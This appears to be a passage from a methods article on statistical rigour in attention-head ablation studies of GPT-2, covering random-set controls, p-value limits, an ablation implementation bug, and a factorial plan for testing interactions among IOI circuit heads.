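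He compared this figure with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412. If k of B random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which is 0.001 for each comparison. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. But both halves use the same template, so this doesn't test how stable the ranking is across kinds of text.

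Huang built the random sets by averaging the effects of single ablations that he had already measured. This took no extra forward passes, but he never ablated five heads together, so the study can't detect interactions among them. Testing a claim about an interaction requires ablating random pairs or groups together in the same way as the selected ones.

The evidence that the five heads are specific to copying was weak. Huang subtracted their effect on an arithmetic task from their effect on copying and got a difference of 0.139, with a p-value of 0.078 against random sets. In a single larger run that he had committed to reporting, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The intact model got none of the arithmetic questions right, so its accuracy there could not fall. It got 99.5 percent right on copying, where accuracy could miss a loss of confidence. Log probability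 could still change on both tasks.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests specificity with a stricter control, the circuits of other tasks. It extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts per task and tested them on 200 others. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random components matched in number and type. But with one extraction method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, and with the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

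Without random controls, an ablation result can even lead to the wrong conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ablated up to 50 of a biological model's heads that matched known gene regulation and found no significant harm, but ablating random heads did cause significant harm. Without that second test, a reader might have concluded that the model tolerates the loss of any 50 heads.

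A selected set of components should be compared with more than one random set, because scores can vary widely between random sets. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 selected sets of 100 heads in a model that reads images and text. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. Individual random sets from matching layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, a range that includes the scores of all 12 selected sets.

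The number of random sets also limits the p-value. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and correcting for 12 tests raises it to 0.57. Kadir and Sonntag therefore compared two selected sets with 250 random ones in a second test, which blocked the heads from attending to the image. Both had larger effects than every random set, and their corrected p-value was 0.048. They were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average, so the number of draws, rather than a weak effect, kept the p-value from being smaller. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 10,296 pairs, this kind of test would need at least 205,919 random draws.

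### Two implementations of one ablation

Dasgupta and colleagues assume that a treatment has no hidden versions. In an ablation study, this means that "ablated" must refer to the same intervention in every run and must be what the researcher thinks it is. Huang found existing code that violates this assumption. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the vector after this multiplication, when each slice already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

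The correct method sets the slice to zero before the multiplication. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. More prompts, paired contrasts and corrections for multiple testing would not have revealed the error, since the wrong intervention also gives precise and repeatable results. Huang added an automatic test that checks whether the code changes only the intended head's slice.

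### A plan for a small study

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the backup head L11H2 begins to help GPT-2 small on the IOI task once the three name movers are ablated. The plan below tests whether this still happens when the S-inhibition head L8H6 is ablated too.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Components | the three name movers as one factor (N), the backup head L11H2 (B), the negative name mover L10H7 (R) and the S-inhibition head L8H6 (S) |
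| Levels | intact, or replaced at every token position by the activation from a matched prompt with new names, none repeated |
| Masks | all 16 combinations |
| Prompts | newly generated, in equal numbers from 20 templates, each run under every mask |
| Contrasts | six pair and four triple Möbius dividends, computed per prompt from the intact model |
| Stopping rule | start with 400 prompts and add 100 at a time until all ten intervals are within ±0.1 of their means, or until 1,000 prompts |

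For each prompt, the replacements for all components come from the same matched prompt under every mask. This keeps the levels fixed and avoids contradictions among the ablated heads. The published interactions predict a dividend of about −0.60 for N and B, and −0.63 for R and S. The new question is how much the interaction between N and B changes when S is ablated, which the NBS dividend measures.

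Purdue University's *Complete Block Design* describes how to choose the number of blocks for an interval of a required length. The published interval for N and B was ±0.044 with 1,000 prompt pairs, which implies a standard deviation of 0.71. Testing ten contrasts lowers the significance threshold to 0.005, or 2.81 standard errors, so an interval of ±0.1 needs (2.81 × 0.71/0.1)² ≈ 400 prompts. Triples combine eight outputs instead of four and will probably vary more, so the rule allows up to 1,000 prompts. The first 400 prompts take 6,400 forward passes, plus 400 to record the replacement activations.

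The stopping rule depends only on the width of the intervals. A researcher who tested for significance after each of ten batches and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would get a false positive about 19 percent of the time when there is no effect. For claims about new templates, researchers should also average the contrasts within each template and compute a second set of intervals from the 20 averages.

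As a control, the researcher can replace B with each of the other 140 heads outside N, ablating each one alone and together with the name movers. On 100 of the prompts, this takes 28,000 forward passes. If L11H2 has a stronger interaction with the name movers than all of these heads, the p-value is 1/141, or 0.007.

The plan should also set the smallest interaction that matters, for example 0.2, before the first run. If an interval lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2, the interaction is negligible for this purpose, even if the interval excludes zero. If the interval lies entirely above +0.2 or entirely below −0.2, the interaction is large enough to matter. If an interval still crosses one of the limits after 1,000 prompts, the study should report that contrast as unresolved.
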